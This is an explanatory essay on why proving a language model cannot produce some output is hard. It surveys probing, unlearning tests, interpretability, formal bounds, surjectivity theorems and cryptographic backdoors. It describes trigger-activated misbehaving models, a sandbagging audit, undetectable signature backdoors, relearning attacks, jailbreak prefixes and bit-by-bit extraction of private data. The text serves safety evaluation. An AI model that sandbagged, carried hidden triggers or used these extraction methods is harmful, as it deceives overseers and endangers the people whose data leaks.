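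The idea of *usable information* makes this precise. Instead of asking how much the activations h reveal about a label y to an ideal reader, it asks how much they reveal to a reader from a limited class V, such as all linear probes:

I_V(h → y) = (lowest average cost of y without h) − (lowest average cost of y given h)

Each minimum is the smallest number of bits that any reader in V needs to encode the correct label, as in excess description length. In the example, guessing takes 1 bit per question. A linear probe can't do better with the activation than without it, so the usable information is 0 bits. For a probe that can square its input, it is 1 bit. Ordinary mutual information, which Deeb and Roger used to define removal, is also 1 bit, because it puts no limit on the reader.

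A failed linear probe supports only the claim that linear probes can extract little about the property from the layer tested, on similar prompts. Even that assumes there was enough training data to find the best linear probe. The result does little to limit what the model itself can extract, because its later layers can do far more than take a weighted sum.

The choice of prompts matters as well. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on a model trained to behave badly whenever its prompt contained a trigger. A linear probe gave triggered prompts higher scores than ordinary ones more than 99% of the time, although its training had included neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. That would make a good alarm in a deployed system. A tester who doesn't know the trigger, however, will probably record only ordinary activations and see nothing wrong. (The team in the sandbagging audit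 looked at activations too, with little success.)

A more powerful probe could help, but it would bring back the first problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a related method that tries to match a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching may be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, they got a perfect match on untrained language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Restricting the search to linear methods avoids this, but Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly.

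There is no principled way to set up a probe so that its failure is conclusive. Testers can, however, run the same probe on a model that never had the knowledge, or on one with random weights. If it scores as well there, its success on the unlearned model is not evidence that the knowledge remains. They can also run it on a model that certainly has the knowledge. If it fails on that model, its failure on the unlearned one is not evidence that the knowledge is gone.

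### Answers a model can recognise but hardly ever gives

The best evidence that models hold facts they don't output comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They put about 1,700 factual questions to three small models, for instance who wrote a certain book or who is married to whom. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer if it had not come up, and had another model mark every answer right or wrong. Their measure of knowledge is a ranking:

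K = share of pairs (one correct answer, one wrong answer) in which the correct one scores higher

The score for a proposed answer can come from the model's visible behaviour, such as the probability that it generates the answer or that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The score can also come from a linear probe applied to the model's activations after it has processed the question and answer together. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on separate questions.

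One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%, and "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 answers. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Ranking by probability got three of these right, the true-or-false question got five, and the probe got all eight.

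The probe beat every outside measure on all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average K was 40% higher than the best outside measure's, with the gap ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Some of those answers may be rare. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. The probe could also have ranked a few correct answers first by luck, or reacted to the way they were written. A test on facts too recent for the models to know would help to rule that out. The probe probably also learned to favour probable answers, because the correct answers in its training data were ones that the models gave with randomness turned off. That bias would work against the finding, since it would lead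 the probe to rank the missing answers low.

These results show that a model's weights can contain an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples, but they don't refute a claim about what the model outputs. The tester supplied the correct answer and the model only had to recognise it, whereas someone who wants an exploit usually doesn't have one to show the probe. When Gekhman and colleagues tried to use the hidden knowledge by having the probe choose among 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been added to the list.

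Recognition can become production when the possible answers are few enough to list. If the person is known to live in a town of 5,000 homes, an attacker with the weights could train a probe on addresses the attacker already knows, then use it to rank all 5,000. With only a chat window, an attacker could ask the model whether each address is correct. The made-up privacy claim in the schema's table excluded prompts that contain the address, so it could remain true even if the address leaked this way. A claim meant to protect that person should also cover guesses that the attacker supplies. A program or a chapter of a book has far too many possible versions to list, so being able to recognise the right one is much less help in producing it.

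### Measuring how much unlearning changed

A tester can also compare the inside of a model before and after unlearning. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measure how sensitive the model's predictions are to each of its weights. For a set of texts C and a weight θᵢ, the sensitivity is

Fᵢ(C) = average over texts x in C of (∂L(x) / ∂θᵢ)²

where L(x) is the model's prediction error on text x. Fᵢ is large if a small change in that weight would strongly affect the error. TRIAGE computes these values before and after unlearning and reports the relative change, separately for texts on the removed subject, texts on neighbouring subjects and general text.

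Ataee and Triantafillou then used 50 documents from the forget set to run the same relearning attack on 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had been made to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge.

| Unlearning methods | Change on removed subject | Change on general text | Accuracy regained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | under 0.1% | under 1% | about 0 points |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1% to 7.6% | 0.2% to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
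| GA, GD, LoKU+FILA | 2.8% to 14.2% | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

Across the 11 versions, those with a larger internal change on the removed subject tended to regain more accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 would mean that the two measures put the versions in exactly the same order. In these versions, a big change in the weights was therefore a sign of less thorough removal.

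The correlation is partly arithmetic, because a model can regain only the accuracy it has lost. The three methods in the first row had hardly lowered the score, so there was little to recover. RMU and Adaptive-RMU had each removed about half of the original accuracy. The original model's score isn't given with these results, but the methods that reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing cut it by 55% to 59%, which puts the original at roughly 56% to 61%. On that estimate, RMU lost 27 to 29 points and regained 27, and Adaptive-RMU lost 30 to 33 and regained 30, so the attack undid nearly all of the unlearning in both cases.

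A relearning test needs to be paired with a test of general ability. The models in the third row scored no better than guessing after unlearning and stayed there after the attack, as they would if the unlearning had succeeded. But they had lost most of their English along with their biology. The typical probability they gave to each token of ordinary text had fallen by a factor of 100 to 1,000. General damage of this kind may also explain TAR's resistance to tampering.

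The correlation is fragile. It comes from one model and one attack strength, and without the three collapsed versions it is 0.68 but no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Ataee and Triantafillou note that a change in sensitivity may mean that the model has lost the knowledge, suppresses it, or reaches it by another route, and they don't present their measure as proof of removal.

Other work looks for the knowledge itself in the model's weights. Ataee and Triantafillou cite ConceptVectors, a 2025 study that looks for localised traces of particular concepts. Finding such a trace after unlearning is good evidence that the method left knowledge behind, but finding none is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because networks often hold the same information in several places. Barez and colleagues warn that even a component with a strong effect on the output may be only a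 small part of the mechanism.

### Listing everything the model represents

All of these methods look for something specific. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic suggested a more ambitious approach, often called *enumerative safety*, which is to list every feature in a model and then show that none of them serves the forbidden behaviour. A *feature* here is a pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as a country or an error in a program. With a complete list, evaluators could check an inability claim without trying every input.

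The first obstacle is that features don't correspond neatly to the network's units. A network can represent many more features than it has units by overlapping them, which researchers call *superposition*. The main tool for separating them is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rebuild the first one's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

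Each d is a pattern in the dictionary, and each z is how strongly that pattern is active. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many active patterns, so nearly all the z's are zero for any one input.

In 2024 Anthropic extracted dictionaries of up to 34 million features from one layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough, but researchers could find features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that came up more often in the training data were much more likely to have their own feature. As a rough rule, a dictionary needs about a billion working features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Anthropic's researchers thought finding all the features in all the layers would probably take much more computing than training the model did.

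Inability claims are often about rare knowledge, where the method is least stable. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same kind of autoencoder twice on the same data, from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match. Rare features tend to vary more between runs than common, clear ones. A feature can also fail to activate on some of the cases it appears to cover. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for that word has absorbed part of it. A tester who relied on the first feature would miss that case.

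Even a complete list of a model's features might not establish what it can produce. A model with no feature for New York City could still specify it by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for New York State. A model might also write an exploit using features for memory layout, programming syntax and debugging, none of which is objectionable. Conversely, a model that can recognise malware in order to refuse it presumably has features for malware, whether or not it can write any. Anthropic's researchers saw this second problem from the start and suggested that the useful claim would be about *circuits*, the chains of features that produce behaviour. For example, one might claim that no feature for deception takes part in certain circuits.

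Circuit tracing has made progress on this, mostly one prompt at a time. A leading method replaces parts of the network with a more readable substitute built from sparse features, then traces how each active feature affects the others. On a single prompt, the substitute can match the original model exactly if researchers copy over the original's attention patterns (which tokens it draws on at each position) and add corrections for the remaining errors. Without such corrections, the substitute for an 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most probable next token for only about half of the prompts. Building the substitute for Gemma 2 9B, a small model by current standards, took nearly 4,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The number of weights in the substitute grows with the square of the number of layers.

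Barez and colleagues also estimate that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is supposed to account for. That is enough to learn a lot about how a model usually does something. But an inability claim depends on the remaining 20% to 40%, because the forbidden output may come from whatever the circuit leaves out.

The substitute creates another gap because two networks can give the same outputs by different internal methods, so the original may contain a mechanism that the substitute lacks. Barez and colleagues give the example of researchers who find no circuit for deception in such a substitute. The researchers can conclude only that they did not find one there, which does not guarantee that the original model has none.

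Some researchers try to train networks that are easier to interpret, for example by forcing most of the weights to be zero. In very small networks, researchers have understood the mechanism well enough to base a proof on it. For a model the size of Claude or GPT, a list of features can reveal an ability that testers missed, but nobody can yet show that the list is complete.

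## Limits on a model's output that can be proved

A proof can cover every prompt, including those no tester would think of. Researchers have proved several limits on what language models can output, but each concerns something a formula can define exactly, such as a token, a ratio of probabilities or a range of numbers. People who ask whether a model can write an exploit usually have a less exact definition in mind.

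### Banning tokens outright

An unaltered softmax gives every token some probability, but a developer can change the scores first. In *constrained decoding*, the developer writes a formal grammar for the permitted outputs, such as the rules of a data format. At each step, a program works out the set A of tokens that the grammar allows next and replaces every other token's score with minus infinity. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the new probabilities:

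q(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ) if i is in A, and 0 otherwise

The sum runs over the tokens j in A. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-service example, masking the option to deny a request cuts its probability from 1.9% to exactly zero, and the probabilities of the other three options rise to 64.9%, 20.6% and 14.5%. No prompt, temperature or number of attempts can then make the model choose denial. The guarantee holds as long as the masking software works and nobody can run the model without it.

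*Attention Meets Reachability* proves, for a whole grammar, that every reply that reaches its end marker obeys the rules. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee that a reply will end, or that a program written this way will do what it should. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle, because models using the method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) generate text almost as fast as they do without a grammar.

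Masking can also make some permitted outputs much more common. Suppose a model begins its reply with A or B equally often, then obeys the grammar 1% of the time after A and 99% of the time after B. If the developer discarded every reply that broke the grammar, 99% of the remaining replies would begin with B. With masking, half of all replies begin with A, because the grammar permits A at the first step and the mask then forces a permitted continuation. A developer may therefore learn little about the masked model by testing the unmasked one.

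The bigger limitation is that a model can express the content of a banned string in other ways. A mask that blocks "14 Mill Lane" still allows "fourteen Mill Lane", a French translation, or a list of numbers that stand for the letters, and a user can ask for any of these. Even a system that can answer only "yes" or "no" may reveal an address. If the address is in a town of 5,000 homes, a user can ask whether it is in the first half of a list of them, keep halving the list, and identify the home within 13 questions, provided that the model knows the address and answers correctly.

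*Decode-Time Grammars* measures how much freedom a mask leaves in a finished reply by summing log₂ of the number of permitted tokens at each step. A yes-or-no reply has 1 bit of freedom. A reply of 100 unrestricted tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 1,560 bits, more than enough to encode an address.

### Tokens that can never rank first

Sometimes the trained weights themselves rule out a token, if the operator turns off randomness and always takes the highest-scoring one. The output layer holds a list of weights w for each token and calculates the token's score as w · x, where x is the final list of activations. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the number of activations, so one token's weights can end up surrounded by those of others. Suppose that

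w₄ = 0.5w₁ + 0.3w₂ + 0.2w₃

Whatever x is, token 4's score is then a weighted average of the other three scores. An average can't exceed the largest of its inputs, so token 4 never ranks first.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models for tokens that could never rank first. Many output layers add a constant to each score, so the researchers used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to check whether any x with values between −100 and 100 would put a given token first. They found such tokens in 13 of 143 translation models and in none of seven language models, which included GPT-2. Most of the tokens were single characters. Only two were word stems, "erecti" and a Russian word for "preliminary".

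The proof does not hold when sampling is on, because sampling can pick a token that ranks second. Grivas and colleagues did not test beam search, a common method in translation that keeps several candidate texts at once. Even when the proof holds, a model can still produce the same word by spelling it with other tokens.

### Bounds relative to a model that never saw the work

Instead of proving that a probability is zero, a developer can prove that training on a particular work raised it only slightly. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model p with a "safe" model that had no access to a copyrighted work C. They call p *k-near access-free* if, for every work and every prompt, no output is more than 2ᵏ times as probable under p as under the safe model. Adding up the outputs in any set Y gives, for a prompt x:

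p(Y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(Y | x)

The table applies this to the address in a town of 5,000 homes and to a 100-token passage that the safe model would write with probability 10⁻¹⁷².

| | Safe model | Limit at k = 1 | Limit at k = 10 | Limit at k = 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Address | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,500 | about 20% | none |
| 100-token passage | 10⁻¹⁷² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷² | 10⁻¹⁶⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶⁹ |

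A leak of ten bits hardly matters for the passage but is very harmful for the address. Vyas and colleagues designed the definition for copyright, and they note that a leak of even a few bits can seriously violate someone's privacy.

Their simplest method splits the training data in two, so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. It then combines the two models:

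p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one, and k for that prompt is at most log₂(1/Z(x)). Suppose each model reproduces a work from its own half of the data 50% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the other. Neither reproduces the other's work, so the minimum of their two probabilities is zero for both works, and the combined model never produces either. In this case, Z(x) is 0.5 and k is 1.

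The method requires each work to appear in only one training document, or at most a few. Quotations, parodies and pirated copies all break this condition. The inequality also gives no protection against a user who pastes the work into the prompt, because the safe model would repeat it too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a word processor can do the same.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a near access-free model can still let users copy its training data word for word. One weakness is that the bound applies to each prompt separately. For example, a model might correctly answer any question of the form "what is bit number i of the book?" A safe model would have to guess and would be right half the time, so the first model is only twice as likely to give the correct answer, and k is 1. A user could then recover a chapter of 20,000 characters, at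 8 bits each, with 160,000 prompts. The paper proves that a similar attack works for any k above zero, although a smaller k requires more prompts.

Another of Cohen's attacks needs only one prompt. The training method produces a model that stores every work under a description of its ideas and recites the work when given that description. Prompted with the description of a given book, the model trained on the half that contains the book always recites it, while the other model gives the book a probability of, say, 10⁻¹⁷². The smaller of the two probabilities is 10⁻¹⁷² for the book and zero for everything else. Dividing by Z, which is also 10⁻¹⁷², makes the book's probability 100%. The theorem of Vyas and colleagues still holds, but for this prompt it allows k to be as high as 571 bits, so it does not rule out reciting the book.

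No developer would train a model this way, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in many natural settings, but the constructions show that the definition alone is not enough. Cohen also describes experiments in which an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi reliably got infringing images from a protected image generator, though their version of the protection differed from the original.

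Legal scholars object to such definitions for other reasons. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by saying they could have copied it from elsewhere. Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that the definitions are too strict about ideas and fair use, which the law permits, and too lenient when the same protected expression appears in many documents. Cohen agrees that they are too lenient in that case, but replies that nobody is proposing to replace copyright law with a formula. A sufficient condition for avoiding infringement can be stricter than the law and still be useful, but it can't be more lenient.

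### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one training item can affect the trained model, usually by adding random noise during training. For any set of outcomes E and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one item:

P(E after training on D) ≤ e^ε × P(E after training on D′) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. The bound applies to the model itself, so it holds whatever people later do with the model, including asking it millions of questions or reading its weights. This closes the gap that Cohen found in near access-freeness.

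Suppose an attacker can use the model in any way and then gets one guess at the woman's address, which would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of being right without her data. If δ is zero, an ε of 1 limits the chance to about 1 in 1,840 and an ε of 5 limits it to about 3%. Above an ε of about 8.5, there is no limit. These figures assume that only one training item contains her address. If ten do, the limit is multiplied by e^ε once for each item, so there is no limit even when ε is 1.

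For copyright, Cohen uses differential privacy to prove a guarantee for careful users. Let β be the chance that a user would copy a protected work while using a model trained without it, and let N be the number of protected works that the training data draws on. If no work appears in more than one item, the user's chance of copying any work from the real model is at most

(e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

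With ε at 5, N at 200,000 and δ at zero, keeping the risk below 10% requires a β of about 3 in a billion. (Cohen gives one in a million, which seems to leave out the factor of e⁵.) Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, so a risk below 10% may be achievable for a wedding toast. A novelist who wants a risk of one in a billion would need a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

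Nobody, including the user, can check a user's β. Cohen also calls it hopeless to build a dataset without shared expression that is large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch. A fine-tuning dataset of tens of thousands of items that meets the same condition seems feasible, though expensive.

### What a transformer can't compute in one pass

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, which have a fixed number of layers. For each new token, they perform a fixed sequence of operations, however hard the question is. This limits what they can compute before outputting that token.

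The proofs compare transformers with circuits of logic gates. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length n. TC⁰ also allows gates that take a majority vote. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results and shows how the limit depends on how many intermediate tokens the model may write before it answers. Some of the results assume an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens.

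| Intermediate tokens | Problems the transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None, with numbers of fixed precision | At most those in AC⁰ |
| None or about log n, with precision that grows like log n | At most those in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | At most those solvable in time proportional to n² |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly those solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve |

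Majority vote is provably outside AC⁰, so a transformer of fixed size and precision can't compute it in one pass for inputs of every length. This proof needs no unproved assumption about circuits, but the proofs of most stronger limits do need one. For example, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) considers a graph made of two separate chains, where the model has to find the end of the chain that contains a given point. A transformer without intermediate steps can't do this for chains of every length if TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class of somewhat deeper circuits. Most researchers expect the two to differ, but in August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as open the weaker claim that some problem solvable in polynomial time is outside TC⁰.

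*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a newer result that does not rely on such conjectures. The result limits what a transformer with several layers can compute, based on the product of its number of attention heads, the length of its activation vectors and its numerical precision. The paper also cites a 2021 experiment on school mathematics problems, in which a model with 6 billion weights scored 20.6% when trained to write out its steps and 5.2% when trained to answer directly.

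Intermediate tokens remove the limit because the model's earlier output becomes input to later steps. The model can imitate an ordinary computer by outputting each operation as a token and, at each step, retrieving the last value stored at the memory location it needs. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of steps strictly enlarges the set of solvable problems.

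These results concern what a model could do with some choice of weights, which training may not find. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) reports a theorem by Kraus and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, transformers can't learn to solve a problem outside TC⁰ at every length, even with intermediate steps. They could still succeed at all the lengths a user cares about without contradicting the theorem.

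The main weakness of these theorems as evidence of inability is that they all concern solving a problem for inputs of every length, which reciting a fixed text doesn't require. A transformer can store an address or a complete exploit in its weights and output it one token at a time, and none of these theorems rules that out. A proof that a model can't *work out* an exploit in one pass would also stop being useful once somebody let the model reason at length or gave it a Python interpreter.

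### Checking a particular network

*Neural network verification* starts from the weights of a trained network and tries to prove a statement about every input in a given region. Most tools calculate a range for each unit, layer by layer. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1, two units each copy it, and the output is the first copy minus the second. The output is always zero, but a tool that treats the two copies as independent can prove only that the output lies between −1 and 1. Splitting the region at 0.5 narrows the range to between −0.5 and 0.5 in each part. More splitting gives tighter bounds but takes more time, and large networks may need far too many splits to be practical.

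*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest annual contest between verification tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, finding proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came a close second with 3,108.

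The largest network had 138 million weights, but most of the statements about image classifiers concern tiny changes to one picture. In one set of problems, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set used two transformers that classify small photographs, and the tools had to prove that changing each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range would not change the classification. These transformers had at most 76,000 weights, about a hundred-thousandth as many as a small Llama model. Some proofs cover every allowed input, but they are for small control networks that take two to six numbers as input.

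Researchers are slowly extending these methods to language models. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates guaranteed limits on the probability that a reply to one prompt will satisfy a given rule. It explores the possible replies as a branching tree. If the finished replies found so far that satisfy the rule have a total probability of 95%, and those that break it have a total of 3%, the true figure must lie between 95% and 97%. Exploring further narrows the range. But *BEAVER* would have to repeat the calculation for every prompt that an inability claim covers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about a transformer's attention that hold for all small changes to one input, so these proofs also cover only a small neighbourhood.

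A proof can use an understanding of how a network works to cover all inputs without checking each one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. These models attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Gross and colleagues used this to write shorter proofs, in which they assumed the worst case for any part of the model they couldn't explain.

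| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the model's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of what the paths do | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less compute than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. But 95.3% is far too low for an inability claim, because it allows wrong answers on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The gap between the proved and the real accuracy comes mostly from small, apparently patternless errors in the weights. In practice these errors largely cancel out, but the proof has to allow for them all adding up. Gross and colleagues found that such errors compound from one part of the model to the next, which is a serious problem for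 networks with many layers.

Researchers have since written proofs of this kind for models that do modular addition (like adding hours on a clock) and related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main bottleneck for larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. The paper explores whether a sparse dictionary of features, similar to a sparse autoencoder's, could supply some of the explanation that a proof needs.

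### Writing down what is forbidden

Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier needs an exact definition of the forbidden set Y. That definition is easy to write for the task of finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has written one for "dangerous biological advice". The same instructions for growing a virus may be routine in a vaccine laboratory and dangerous when given to someone who lacked only that step.

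One workaround is to use another network to define the set. The verification contest includes a generator that draws road scenes with a vehicle at a requested distance. No formula can calculate how far away a vehicle in a picture is, so a second network estimates the distance, and the tools try to prove that the estimate stays close to the request. A successful proof is therefore only about the estimate, which may be wrong. A proof that a chatbot never writes anything a safety classifier flags would have the same weakness, because it would not rule out dangerous text that the classifier misses.

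In the contest's language problems, a language model converts a sentence and several rewordings of it into points in a 30-dimensional space. The tools then try to prove that a small classifier gives the same label everywhere in the smallest box containing those points. The box stands in for the sentence's meaning, but it may leave out other rewordings and include sentences that mean something else.

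Attack code allows a more exact definition. A developer can define Y as the programs that break into a specified test machine within a minute, and a computer can check whether a program meets this definition by running it. But the definition leaves out programs that break into only other machines.

Near access-freeness and differential privacy avoid the problem because their inequalities hold for every possible set Y. Cohen can therefore leave "substantially similar" for the courts to define. To get an actual probability from the inequality, someone still has to estimate how often the comparison model would produce an output in Y. It would almost never produce a long passage from a novel, but it may often produce an exploit, because a model that has never seen a particular exploit may still know enough programming to write one.

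It can be easier to define what a system may output than what it must not. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) gives guaranteed limits, even against hostile prompts, on the probability that a model built for a narrow task will produce text outside its subject. This suits a customer-service chatbot. It would help much less with an assistant that writes software, because its permitted outputs have to include programs, and some programs are exploits.

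## Theorems that stand against a general guarantee

Several theorems seem to rule out any claim that a model cannot produce something. They concern what some input could make a network output, what a tester can detect and what a filter can block. All rest on assumptions that real models only partly meet.

### An input for every output

A function is *surjective* if every possible output comes from at least one input. If a chatbot were surjective, every text would have at least one prompt that produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that many building blocks of modern neural networks are surjective.

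Their main result concerns *pre-layer normalisation*, which most modern transformers use. Each part of the network receives a list of numbers x, rescales a copy of it to a standard size, computes something from the copy and adds the result to the original:

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

LN rescales a copy of x to a standard size, f is the computation applied to that copy, and adding the original x is the *residual connection*. Because the copy has a standard size, f(LN(x)) can't exceed some limit, however large x is.

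Suppose x is a single number, f(LN(x)) always lies between −3 and 3, and an attacker wants the output, x + f(LN(x)), to equal 10. The output is at most 10 when x is 7 and at least 10 when x is 13. Since the output changes continuously with x, some x from 7 to 13 gives exactly 10.

For longer lists, the attacker needs an x that satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)), where y is the desired output. The right-hand side is limited in size, so it maps a large enough ball of points into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous function that does this maps at least one point to itself, and that point is the input the attacker needs. A chain of surjective parts is surjective, so the result extends to a whole transformer.

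This proof works for any weights. Some other parts are only *almost always* surjective, meaning the exceptions have zero volume among all possible settings of the weights. In the same sense, a random number between 0 and 1 is almost never exactly 0.5. Jiang and Haghtalab argue that training is random enough that it is very unlikely to hit an exception. The definition of almost always surjective also ignores a set of outputs with zero volume.

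| Part of the network | Almost always surjective? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any continuous computation with pre-layer normalisation and a residual connection | Yes | The added x can outgrow the limited term |
| Retention, a simplified form of attention | Yes | One term grows with the cube of the input |
| Ordinary softmax attention by itself | No | For a range of weights, a limit on the first output also limits the second |
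| A simple two-layer network (perceptron) by itself | No | If all the weights leading to one output number are positive, that number has a minimum |

A transformer contains both of the parts that lack the property, but the normalisation and residual connection around each part restore it.

### Vectors and prompts

The inputs in these proofs are arbitrary lists of numbers, but a chatbot's user can enter only tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems therefore don't directly apply to attacks by prompt.

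They also prove that a simplified version of token-by-token generation is never surjective. If a transformer's output vector becomes its next input, the next output must lie within a fixed distance of that vector, so the transformer cannot produce some pairs of consecutive outputs. But a real model turns the vector into a token before using it as input, so this result doesn't settle the question for chatbots either.

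Simple counting is more informative about chatbots with the randomness turned off, since each prompt then has only one reply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, prompts of 100 tokens can produce at most one in 10⁴⁷⁰ of the possible 200-token replies. Nearly all long texts are therefore impossible to get from short prompts, but counting does not show whether the dangerous ones are.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, apply similar reasoning to steering, in which a tester adds a chosen vector to the model's activations. They build on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), which shows that different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states. The possible prompts correspond to separate points in a continuous space of states, and Mishra and colleagues prove that steering almost surely moves the model to a state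 that no prompt produces. They warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt could do the same. The warning is sound, but the proof doesn't rule out a prompt that produces the same text, since different internal states can lead to the same tokens.

The theorem applies more directly to image generators, because their starting noise is a list of numbers. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that generators that add no further randomness are almost always surjective from noise to picture, however they were trained. Anyone who controls the noise can in principle get any picture from such a model, including one of a concept the developer erased. This is another reason noise searches need a control, such as the untrained network in *TINA+*.

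### When the input has to contain the answer

Jiang and Haghtalab tested their method on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They chose 45 target texts: 20 sentences from *New York Times* articles of 2025, which the model can't have seen, and 25 strings of random words. For each token, they adjusted an input vector over 200 steps to make the model's output match the target. The search succeeded for all 45 texts and took about ten seconds per token.

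GPT-2's training data contained no news from 2025, but the search had access to the target text and could store it in the input vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab similarly argue that in copyright cases, an output from an unusual input may be poor evidence of what the model learned. They also point out that a function that copies its input is surjective. A claim that a model cannot produce something can therefore be true of a surjective model if the claim excludes inputs that contain the answer.

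An input that makes a model produce a particular output may exist and still be infeasible to find. Searching for such an input also requires knowing the output, so an attacker who doesn't know a woman's address can't use this kind of search to get it.

The attacker may need to know only part of the output, though. Some jailbreaks force a reply to begin with a phrase such as "Sure, the answer is", and the model is then likely to continue with information the attacker lacked. With robots, the attacker may already know the whole harmful output, such as the path that would make a drone hit somebody, and need only the input that causes it.

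### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key control a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. With a backdoor, the company could secretly sell applicants a small change to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval.

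Their first construction works on any classifier. It uses a *digital signature*, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier and treats one part of each input as a message and another as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check changes the classifier's answer.

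A tester without the key can't find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. If guessing a signature is as hard as guessing a 128-bit number, three billion random inputs have about one chance in 10²⁹ of including a valid one. A cleverer search doesn't help, provided that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

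This result applies to testers who can only query the model. Someone with the weights might notice the signature check, which the construction does not hide, but they still couldn't trigger it. Fine-tuning may not remove the check, because most natural versions of it persist through further training.

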